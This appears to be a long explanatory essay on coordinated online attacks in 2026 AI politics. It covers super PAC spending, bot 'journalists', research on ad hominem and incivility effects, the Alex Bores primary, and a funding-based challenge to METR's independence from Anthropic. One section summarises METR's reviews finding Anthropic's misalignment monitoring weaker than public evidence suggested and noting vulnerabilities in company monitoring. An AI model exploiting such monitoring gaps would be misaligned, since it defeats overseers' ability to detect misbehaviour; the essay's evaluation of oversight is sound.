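OpenAI had told *WIRED* in May that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. In June it added that it didn't direct the super PAC or have visibility into its operations, and that its president, Greg Brockman, supported the group in a personal capacity. Neither statement covers who ran the two accounts.

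Leading the Future gave a more revealing reply in an earlier case. Nathan Calvin of Encode had received an odd press inquiry from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called Acutus. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* recounts that he forwarded it to Johnston, who ran it through an AI detector, and that the reporter turned out to be software. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* notes that only four posts on X linked to the site, two of them from the president of a public relations firm. The firm worked for a company whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future.

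Futurism rightly said this was "not a smoking gun", but evidence too weak to support an accusation may still justify asking a question. Leading the Future then said that a third-party vendor had apparently used Acutus without its knowledge, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. The connection was therefore real, though the reply doesn't establish how much the super PAC knew.

### Problems with Johnston's September analysis

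Johnston used a different method in September 2026, when he traced much of the backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation to accounts with industry ties. His keyword searches, aimed at the attacks he was studying, would have found anyone who typed "doomer cult" but might have missed a critic who wrote "I don't think these tests measure what they claim to." That makes a backlash look more uniform and more hostile than it was. Johnston also used AI tools, which may misclassify sarcastic posts as sincere. The best check would be to have two people independently label a few hundred of the posts, then compare their labels with his.

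The larger problem is that Johnston had no comparison group. All nine lines of attack spiked after Coxon resigned, but almost any claim about AI would spike after a post with over 100 million views. A fairer test would collect posts that *praised* Coxon in the same weeks, using equally targeted keywords, and measure what share came from people with ties to AI safety groups or their funders. If the two shares were similar, Johnston's finding would mean only that people who work in AI politics post about it a lot.

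Johnston is also a campaigner. Readers can check the tracking links and archived posts for themselves, but they have to trust his choice of what to investigate. His organisation, the Midas Project, published the January, September and November investigations, and he co-wrote the June one, so they aren't independent of one another. The Urban Legend investigation did publish its data and report that three of the promoted articles were cautionary about AI or favoured safety. Somebody may well have paid influencers to promote those too.

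### The same checks on safety groups

Running these checks on AI safety groups would turn up plenty of signs of coordination. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced online creators. Fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's impact on society, so about a dozen people, some of whom had been making videos about romance novels or climate change, began posting about AI in the same two months. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got 1.6 million views from one paid YouTube collaboration, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026.

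Campaigns have always recruited speakers, and there is nothing wrong with that if the audience can tell who asked for a message and who paid for it. A petition meets this test, and so does an email asking supporters to write to a senator, even if 50,000 of them send the same letter. A campaign that pays a commentator to post as if unprompted is concealing its organising, even if the commentator agrees with the message.

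By this test, the safety groups' programmes are open, since the Future of Life Institute takes applications on its website. But someone who watches one video won't see the application form, so every paid video needs a clear label. Payment doesn't always change what a creator thinks. Hank Green, whose *SciShow* ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

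The industry does much of its organising openly as well. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Google's public archive lists the super PAC Think Big as the sponsor of an ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA". Another ad praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Anyone can look up the sponsor, but few voters would guess from the name "Think Big" that AI investors backed it.

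Safety groups also keep some donors secret. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, hasn't disclosed all of its donors, and Transformer published an article asking why. Advocates who criticise Build American AI for its secrecy should ask their own allies to disclose their donors too. They should also want to know whether the report that a public relations firm quietly arranged Coxon's interviews is true.

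### Adding up the evidence

Dana can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each sign should change the estimated probability that a pile-on is coordinated. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10% of sudden bursts of criticism are coordinated, and similar wording appears in 60% of coordinated bursts and 15% of others. Suppose also that investigators find linked accounts, such as ones with tracking codes from the same campaign, in 30% of coordinated bursts and 2% of others. The table applies these rates to 1,000 bursts.

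| What Dana has found | Coordinated bursts that fit | Other bursts that fit | Chance of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Similar wording | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Similar wording and linked accounts, if the signs are independent | 18 | 2.7 | 87% |
| Similar wording and linked accounts, if innocent communities often produce both | 18 | 13.5 | 57% |

Similar wording is four times as common in coordinated bursts as in ordinary ones, but there are so many more ordinary bursts that similar wording alone puts the chance of coordination at only 31%. The linked accounts are 15 times as common in coordinated bursts, so adding that evidence raises the chance to 87%.

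That last step assumes that the two signs are independent, meaning that ordinary bursts with similar wording are no more likely than other ordinary bursts to have linked accounts. This is often false. Members of a close-knit forum may copy one another's phrases and also share one another's links. If 10% of ordinary bursts with similar wording also have linked accounts, instead of 2%, the chance of coordination is only 57%. In the worst case, every ordinary burst with linked accounts also has similar wording. Then 18 ordinary bursts show both signs, the same number as coordinated bursts that do, and the chance falls to 50%.

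Dana could also easily count the same evidence twice. If she notices that her critics use similar words, and then runs software that links accounts *because* they use similar words, she has learned almost nothing new and her estimate should stay near 31%.

The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 1% of bursts are coordinated, the same two signs raise the chance to 38%, even if they are independent. If Dana looks for similar wording and doesn't find it, her estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%.

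Even the 87% is only the chance that somebody organised part of the burst, not that any particular critic belonged to the organised part. If an organiser was behind 300 of the 3,000 replies, the other 2,700 came from people who wrote to Dana on their own, and they would be right to resent being called bots.

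## Estimating the damage to the target and to the attackers

People who read the replies to Dana's chart may trust her less afterward, and some may trust her critics less. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly by showing people attacks on scientists and politicians. None of these experiments involved AI safety advocates, so applying the results to them takes some guesswork.

### Which accusations hurt

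Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked 439 college students to rate 24 scientific claims from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Twelve were included only to disguise the study's purpose. Of the other twelve, six appeared alone and six came with a sentence attacking the scientist, the evidence or both. The researchers chose obscure or invented topics so that students wouldn't have firm opinions about them. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

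The team then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The table shows by how many points each attack lowered support for a claim.

| Attack | What people read about the foot-powder researcher | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed evidence | His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Misconduct in this study | Investigators found that he fabricated some of its data | 0.70 | 0.67 |
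| Misconduct in an earlier study | Investigators found that he fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Poor education | His degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sloppy work | Many researchers in his field feel that he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

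The first four attacks had moderate effects, between 0.39 and 0.65 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 66% of students would have rated a claim worse than its usual average after the conflict-of-interest charge, compared with 50% if the charge had no effect. The differences among these four attacks were too small to be statistically reliable, so the table doesn't show that old misconduct hurts more than bad evidence. The last two attacks had no reliable effect.

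Telling people who paid a scientist therefore did about as much damage as telling them the study had no control group. The researchers had expected flawed evidence to matter more. They explain the result with a model in which trust depends on someone's ability, goodwill and integrity. Fraud and outside payments are reasons to think a scientist might mislead you, while a weak degree only suggests the scientist is less able. Participants seem to have cared much more about being misled than about a scientist's ability.

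The wording of the charges may explain part of the difference. An official investigation had established the misconduct, and the consulting payments were stated as fact, but the charge of sloppiness was gossip about what colleagues felt. Readers may care about competence and still ignore vague rumours about it. But the remark about the university was more specific and was no more effective, which favours the researchers' explanation.

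The effect of "doomer grifter" on Dana is hard to predict from this. It attacks her honesty, which was the damaging kind of attack, but it comes with no supporting fact, and Barnes and colleagues didn't test bare insults. The remark that her salary comes from a fund that lobbies for AI rules is much more like the foot-powder payments. It could well hurt her as much as the eleven accidents she counted twice.

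Critics may gain little by attacking both the person and the evidence. Saying that the scientist had faked the data, which does both, did no more damage than saying that the evidence was flawed. The researchers suggest that the first serious charge may destroy most of the trust that can be lost. But faking data is a single accusation, so the experiment didn't really test what happens when a critic adds a remark about someone's salary to a separate point about their data.

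Experts may react differently from the public. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which scientists cared much more about a researcher's methods than about the source of funding. If AI researchers do the same, the salary remark would hurt Dana less with them than with voters.

The participants also had only the scientist's word to rely on, whereas Dana's readers can add up her list themselves. The participants gave their ratings straight away and heard no reply from the scientist, so the experiments can't show how long the damage lasts or how much of it a good reply would repair.

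A conflict-of-interest charge can hurt a true claim as easily as a false one. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say biomedicine is rife with conflicts of interest, and they suspect that this tactic has helped the anti-vaccine movement. AI safety advocates who answer every critic with "look who funds him" use the same tactic, which would probably work just as well when the critic is right.

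### What rudeness costs the attacker

Barnes and colleagues asked participants to rate only the scientific claims, not the accusers, so they couldn't measure any damage to the accusers. The best evidence on damage to attackers comes from politics. Frimer and Skitka (2018), in *The Montagu Principle*, tested the popular idea that politicians please their most partisan supporters by insulting opponents. They combined studies of politicians' approval over time with experiments, some of which used real exchanges between Donald Trump and his adversaries.

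Incivility lowered politicians' approval, even among their own supporters. The University of Winnipeg, where Frimer works, reports that Trump's most loyal supporters thought better of him when he answered a personal attack civilly. Frimer's explanation was that they love him "not because but in spite of his uncivil style". Pacific Standard's *Are Trump's Tweets Self-Defeating?* reports that the insults also didn't make people think any worse of the opponents.

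This is consistent with the foot-powder experiments, in which some personal attacks did hurt the target, because readers learn mostly about the attacker from an insult but learn about the target from a documented payment. Someone who wants to damage Dana would do more harm by publishing who funds her than by calling her names. The same is true of an advocate who wants to damage a venture capitalist.

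Dana may be more vulnerable to insults than Trump's opponents were, because most voters already had opinions about well-known politicians. A stranger who first hears of Dana as a "grifter" knows nothing else about Dana to weigh against the insult.

Aggressive scientists also lose trust. Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021), in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, showed 222 trainee teachers a newspaper article about two scientific experts who disagreed. Some read a version in which the experts argued neutrally, and others read one in which they were uncivil. Those who read the neutral version thought both experts had more expertise, integrity and goodwill. The style made no difference to how useful the trainees thought the findings would be in the classroom.

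Even one rude phrase can make people trust a critic less. In a study of debates about health research, people found a science communicator who wrote about "methodological mistakes" more trustworthy than one who wrote about "really dumb methodological mistakes". They also found the information more credible without the insult, though the trainee teachers' ratings don't support that result. Either way, a critic who calls Dana's double-counting "really dumb" gives people a reason to doubt a correct point.

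*Incivility Does Not Exist* found that whether people punish an uncivil candidate depends partly on whether they see the behaviour as uncivil. People who had authoritarian tendencies, populist beliefs or "darker" personalities, or who felt marginalised, tended to see less incivility. Part of the audience may therefore see a post as plain speaking even if Dana's colleagues find it vile.

A rude person might even help milder allies. Feinberg and Frimer found in 2022 that incivility makes people less interested in what a politician has to say. But they cautioned, in a quote published by PsyPost, that an uncivil politician could make civil members of the same party look better by contrast. Similarly, an advocate who screams at AI company employees might make a soft-spoken researcher seem reasonable. Or people might decide that the two belong to the same unpleasant group. Feinberg and Frimer left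 the question to future research.

### What rude comments do to everyone else

A crowd's rudeness can also change how people see the subject under discussion. UW-Madison (2013) announced an experiment in which 2,338 Americans read a balanced blog post about nanotechnology, the manipulation of materials at the smallest scales. The researchers varied the civility of the comments below the post. Name-calling led some people to think the technology was riskier and others to think it was safer, depending on what they had thought of it beforehand.

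*The “Nasty Effect”* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues) reports that rude comments divided people by how religious they were and how much they already supported nanotechnology. An average can hide this kind of effect. If half of readers become 10% more worried and the other half 10% less, the average level of worry stays about the same, but the two halves have moved further apart.

If rude comments about AI have the same effect, a vicious thread under Dana's chart would leave worried people more worried and enthusiasts more relaxed. That would make it harder for either side to persuade the other, largely regardless of which side had been rude. But many people already had opinions about AI by 2026, so a few rude comments might move them less than comments about nanotechnology moved people in 2013.

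Comments can also hurt the person who wrote the post. Earlier research found that factual criticism lowers readers' trust in a scientist. Nowak and Krämer note in *When the public disagrees* that arguments on social media are often more emotional than factual, so these findings may not apply to a typical pile-on. The few people who politely explain the double-counting could do Dana more harm than hundreds who only jeer.

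### Why likes are a bad measure

Insults can do well on social media even when they do badly with the public. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed the other side got more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with it constructively. But a broader sample of Americans, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets.

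For example, suppose a post calling Dana a grifter reaches 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 already dislike AI safety advocates and 90,000 have no firm view. If 5% of the first group like the post, its author sees 500 likes. If 3% of the second group decide that the author is nasty and untrustworthy, the post has put off 2,700 people, none of whom tell the author. A polite post about the double-counting might get 100 likes and put nobody off. Judged by likes, the insult would look five times as successful, though it did its author far more harm.

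Allies already believe the accusation, so for them the post mainly shows whose side its author is on, and liking it shows that they are on the same side. Undecided people don't know whom to believe, and the author's tone is one of the few clues they have. Most allies may not enjoy the insult either, since Frimer and Skitka found that politicians' own supporters preferred civility. The likes may come from a small, noisy part of the author's side.

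*Incivility is rising among American politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla et al., 2022) found that uncivil tweets attracted more likes and retweets, and that politicians who got these rewards tended to become more uncivil. Brady's team found that ordinary users respond in a similar way to likes for outrage.

Work from 2026 suggests that attackers gain little beyond attention. Rovine's *Insults Get Attention, Not Results, for Some U.S. Lawmakers* describes a study that used a language model to identify personal attacks in more than 2.2 million public statements by members of the 118th Congress. Marc Jacob, one of the researchers, told the Kellogg Institute that personal attacks were associated with much more media coverage but did not correlate with fundraising, vote margins, legislative success or personal wealth.

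Members who insult people did no worse than their colleagues by these measures, so this doesn't show that insults hurt them. The study is also correlational, and insults might win votes in some districts and lose them in others. The evidence on donations is conflicting. Matt Grossmann, who interviewed the political scientist Mia Costa, summarised her research as showing that attacks on the other party bring in donations, viral tweets and cable news appearances, but that most Americans don't like or reward such attacks.

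AI companies and safety groups depend on the decisions of a few people, such as senators, governors, journalists and donors. Some of these people surely enjoy insults, but a critic who wants to persuade the others can't tell from a post's likes whether it persuades them.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents. In October 2025 he began running for a congressional seat that covers much of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that only the party's June 2026 primary really mattered. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that the AI industry's super PACs would try to defeat him as a warning to other politicians. It also reported that he raised $1.2 million on his first day, apparently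 faster than any House candidate before him.

Leading the Future and its affiliates later spent about $8 million against Bores. Fortune (2026) describes a commercial break during a televised debate in which three of the five ads were about him. One, from the super PAC Think Big, said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Another, supporting him, had a robotic voice introduce itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump’s megadonors".

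The "bought and sold" ad, which AI investors paid for, accused Bores of a conflict of interest, a kind of charge that worked in the foot-powder experiments. The charge had some factual basis by then. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that groups partly funded by Anthropic had put more than $10 million behind Bores by mid-June. But most of that money came after the attacks had started. By early March, his opponents had spent $1.95 million on attack ads, while the safety groups had spent about $600,000 supporting him. Money that arrives because a candidate is under attack is weak evidence that he was bought.

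Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had 40,106 votes (39.1%) to Bores's 35,822 (35%) with 87% of ballots counted (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

Nathan Calvin of Encode drew the opposite conclusion. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash to its ads brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also thought it significant that the super PAC didn't celebrate, though it had little reason to, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to halt construction of new data centres. On election night, Lasher said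 he wouldn't take his cues from either of the big AI companies.

Polls don't settle how the attacks affected Bores. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, a March poll from the safety group Public First Action had Bores in the lead with 20%, while one from Leading the Future had him at 11%, well behind the leader. Each poll favored the side that paid for it. A third poll, for rival candidate George Conway's campaign, also put Bores at 11%.

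Even perfect polls couldn't show what the attack ads did, because too much else was going on:

- Supporters of AI safety spent $19 million on Bores's behalf, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him, by the count in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.
- Lasher got $10 million of help from a super PAC that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed.
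- Lasher was also the choice of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had support from the governor and much of the local party establishment. Rogelberg notes that people expected him to win.
- Bores was little known at the start, and candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn who they are.

The result was also close enough for a small effect to have decided it. On the votes counted that night, Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters, or 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Leading the Future's ads may have defeated Bores by moving that many voters to Lasher, or they may have backfired and brought him close to winning. The only way to find out would have been to show the ads to some voters at random and keep them from others.

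The ads may also have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send them a signal. If a state legislator dropped an AI bill after watching what happened to Bores, the ads worked, regardless of who won in Manhattan. At least one politician was not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had faced White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and had campaigned openly against AI super PAC money, and he won his state senate race on the same day. But politicians don't usually announce that they have given up on an idea, so there is no count of those who were deterred.

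Looking at more races doesn't help much. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. According to Stan, Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most of the losers were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, and the biggest loss, in Ohio, involved only cryptocurrency money. Public First's own network had spent $960,000 in a primary on one of the losers, an Alabama Republican.

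Counting every race would instead overstate the super PAC's influence, because most of the seats were safe. White describes a strategy of giving small sums to near-certain winners, which makes a super PAC look powerful without changing any results.

### Likely costs by type of attack

In this table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect on scientists, politicians or views of a technology. Applying a tested result to AI safety advocates or their critics is still a guess. "Inferred" means no experiment here measured the effect directly. Points refer to the six-point scale that Barnes and colleagues used.

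| Type of attack | Likely cost to the target | Likely cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Polite criticism of the evidence | **Tested (science):** about 0.6 points less support for the claim | **Inferred:** little, if the criticism is correct |
| Misconduct that an investigation has confirmed | **Tested (science):** 0.7 to 0.9 points | **Inferred:** little if true, a lot if it turns out to be false |
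| Conflict of interest with a named payer | **Tested (science):** 0.6 to 0.8 points | **Inferred:** little if true, though people may ask who pays the attacker |
| Doubts about ability or education | **Tested (science):** close to nothing | **Tested (science):** less trust, if the wording is aggressive |
| Bare insult | **Tested (politics):** no clear loss. **Inferred:** possibly more for someone unknown | **Tested (politics):** lower approval, even among supporters |
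| Many rude comments | **Tested (nanotechnology):** opinions on the technology move apart. **Inferred:** some loss of trust in the target | **Inferred:** opponents become harder to persuade |
| Expensive attack ads | **Inferred (Bores):** unknown, and may even help | **Inferred (Bores):** the money, and possibly a backlash |
| Legal demands | **Inferred (OpenAI's subpoenas):** lawyers' fees, time and lost insurance | **Inferred (OpenAI's subpoenas):** a worse reputation, including among its own staff |

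## Deciding which criticisms to answer

Dana can't answer 3,000 replies, and most of them don't need an answer. She can sort them in five steps:

1. Divide the attack into separate claims, since one post often makes several.
2. Mark each claim as a checkable fact, an inference or an insult.
3. Check the facts, including the unwelcome ones, before replying to anything.
4. Decide which claims deserve an answer.
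5. Choose who should answer, and where.

The "doomer grifter" reply contains an insult, two factual claims (about who pays Dana and about double-counting), and an implied inference that she inflated the count because of who pays her. If both claims are true, Dana should correct the chart and confirm who pays her. She can answer the inference by explaining how the duplicates got in, perhaps because two databases listed the same accidents under different dates. She can ignore the insult.

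People who reply before checking tend to deny too much. If Dana starts with "none of this is true", her critics need only one duplicated accident to make her look dishonest. In the experiments on scientists, doubts about honesty did far more damage than doubts about ability.

Claims are easy to misclassify. Targets are tempted to treat an unwelcome fact as an insult because it came with one, and attackers often state inferences as facts. A useful test is to ask which record would settle the claim. If two people could agree on every record and still disagree about the claim, it is an inference.

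### Kevin Bass's charge against METR

In his September essay, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" to Anthropic. On 14 September Kevin Bass posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate.

Bass's argument starts with Dustin Moskovitz, who put Anthropic stock into his foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass, that stock grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now funds a network of AI safety groups. He says METR is one of these groups and therefore needs Anthropic to survive.

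| What Bass claimed | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures holds over $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock | Fact | The foundation's accounts |
| Good Ventures is the main funder of METR's network | Fact | Grant records and METR's list of donors |
| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | Fact | METR's accounts |
| The same people move between these organisations | Fact | Staff lists and career histories |
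| METR can't give an independent verdict on Anthropic | Inference | No single record, though its verdicts are evidence |
| Anthropic's ideology "infects humans" like a virus | Insult | Nothing |

Bass also wrote that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI, and that it explains Jacob Coxon. METR can let the journalists and Coxon answer those claims.

### What the records show

Bass was right that Moskovitz has a large stake. A *New York Times* article that Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* says that he was a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board and was likely to make billions when the company went public in November. The article doesn't confirm the $7.7 billion figure, but the argument would be much the same at $5 billion.

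The claim about the payroll is false if Bass meant it literally. METR is funded mainly by donations and says that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". METR's *Why donate?* adds that it can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. It used to be less strict. In an undated fundraising post, METR's Elizabeth Barnes said it was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Someone who remembers the old rule could fairly ask when it changed and how much METR had accepted from them by then.

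Bass's charge fits Accenture better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

AI companies do give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, estimates that these are worth millions of dollars and argues that an organisation that takes them isn't financially independent. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd to make charities pay Anthropic so that its models can be inspected. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, so they save it money it would otherwise have to raise. METR discloses this on the same page where it says it takes no company funding.

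The claim about Good Ventures is partly right. METR's published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It doesn't include Good Ventures or Moskovitz's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. But the list ends with "many others", so their absence is only weak evidence that they haven't supported METR.

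Gyges found two indirect links. Coefficient Giving funded the research group that METR split off from in 2023. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If that total includes the RAND grant, the grant makes up about 14% of it. Some of METR's other donors, particularly those who give through pooled funds, may also own Anthropic shares, so the proportion of money from people with a stake in the company could be higher. The records support the claim that some of METR's money comes from people who profit when Anthropic does, which is much less than Bass claimed but still worth knowing.

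Bass was largely right about the staff. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees previously held prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving. METR's staff list now includes Joe Benton, presumably the one who backed Coxon in September while he was an Anthropic researcher. METR has also written that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

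### Whether the money changed METR's verdicts

Even if every fact on Bass's list were true, METR might still judge Anthropic fairly. For the money to bias its reviews, METR's staff would have to expect a harsh review to hurt Anthropic's value, expect that loss to shrink their own budget, doubt that other donors would fill the gap, and then soften their findings. Even sincere staff might do this without noticing, as people often do when their friends and funders are on one side.

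Bass's version is hard to test because he says METR profits both from Anthropic's success and from fear of AI. An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic would play down the danger, and one that wanted to spread fear would play it up, so he could explain any verdict METR reached. A better version would predict that METR will be alarming about AI in general but gentle with Anthropic.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident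 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR says Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and altered no conclusions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator whose judgment was for sale would publish a review this critical 20% of the time, and an independent one 60% of the time. A reader who had thought there was a 30% chance that METR was for sale should lower it to about 13%. A cynic could reply that METR needed to look tough after a month of attacks for being soft on Anthropic, which would make the review weaker evidence. But METR had already reported finding new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March,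 six months before Bass's post.

The cynic could also point out that METR gave Anthropic the conclusion it wanted twice within a few weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The fairest test would be to compare how METR treats Anthropic and OpenAI when the evidence against them is similar. In October METR also reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, so there is no obvious favouritism, but two exercises are too few to settle the question.

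### The better critic

Gyges published a day or two after Bass, and Gyges's criticism deserves an answer more than Bass's does. Much of it would hold even if METR returned every dollar and token. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom test models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. And an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

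In this essay, Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie". That is a claim about Amodei's motives, and the staffing figures don't support it. METR can answer the criticism about staffing without responding to the accusation of lying.

METR had conceded part of the criticism years earlier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "informal" pilots and says METR didn't yet have the formal access agreements it thought evaluators needed.

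METR has since gained access, on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the six METR employees with equipment and workspace, and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. This operational dependence looks like a bigger weakness than Moskovitz's shares, but Bass's post doesn't mention it.

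### METR's explanation and what it left out

METR's public response was calm. Its president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, about two weeks after Bass's post. Painter (2026) began *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* by saying that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Reporting observations is a sensible way to handle a charge of bias, because other people can often check an observation without trusting the observer, but it doesn't disclose who funds METR.

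METR's web page about itself does more. It names donors, mentions the free tokens and a small contract with the European AI Office, and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. Its account of its funding still leaves several questions open:

- How much did each donor give?
- Which of the large donors own shares in AI companies?
- What are the free tokens worth?
- Why isn't the RAND grant on the list?

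Another evaluator, Transluce, has shown how to answer questions like these. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that in 2025 Transluce got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce takes money that METR now refuses, but readers can more easily judge how much that money might matter because Transluce publishes the percentages.

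METR could also publish more of its evidence so that people don't have to trust it as much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking personally, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science is too immature for evaluators to "verify" safety claims, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. But METR can't publish everything, because Anthropic says that some of what it shows evaluators could help criminals or competitors. METR's funding and friendships still matter because people have to trust it about whatever stays private.

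### Does every critic deserve an answer?

Effective altruists have long disagreed about how much criticism to answer. Some think that spending time on bad criticism harms people's judgment. After reading twenty silly attacks on AI safety, you may be tired and start to feel that your own position is the virtuous one and that the critics are all alike. Then you dismiss the twenty-first attack because it sounds like the others, even if it is right. People who hold this view recommend looking for good criticism instead of passing bad criticism around to laugh at it. They admit that people are biased judges of attacks on their own work, and so may mistake the most threatening criticism for bad criticism.

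Elmore (2024) argues in *Criticism is sanctified in EA* that answering criticism takes time and that people may abandon useful projects because a critic made them feel foolish. Elmore calls the feeling of being under attack and having to defend yourself "hot spikies". This feeling makes a reply seem urgent when it often isn't.

Some of the replies to Elmore were good. One commenter pointed out that the movement's forum has no peer reviewers or fact-checkers, so it relies on critical readers to find errors. Another thought that effective altruists criticise ordinary members too much and their leaders and funders too little, and mentioned the family and financial ties between Anthropic and the movement's main funder. This insider made a version of Bass's complaint two years before he did, without the comparison to a virus that Bass used.

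Other effective altruists think silence is the bigger mistake. Far more people read an argument online than take part in it, and if nobody answers a false claim, people repeat it until it sounds like common knowledge. Someone who hears the claim and looks for a reply should be able to find one.

These two positions are more compatible than they look. The advice to ignore bad criticism is mainly for people who want to improve their own work, while the case against silence concerns what the public will believe. METR can decide that Bass has nothing to teach it about testing AI and still publish a list of donors for his readers.

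Ignoring every critic harms a movement later. In a 2021 post, Devin Kalish described how movements tend to answer critics generously at first, then get tired and mostly stop, and finally make jokes in which the critic is obviously stupid. His example of the generous stage is from 2013, when two people from Charity Navigator, which rates charities, published a bad-tempered attack on "defective altruism". William MacAskill emailed them to find the core of the disagreement, then wrote a short, polite reply in the same publication. In 2021 Émile Torres published an attack that Kalish considered much better argued, but MacAskill barely responded.

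Kalish sympathises with people who are worn out, and asks only that they stop short of making jokes. By then, he warns, members may have forgotten the real answer to a criticism, and they won't notice if the criticism has become true since they last thought about it. Members who take it seriously will leave, making the movement even less self-critical. He admits that he wrote the first draft in about an hour and relied on impressions. Commenters also pointed out that somebody else had answered Torres, and that MacAskill didn't have to.

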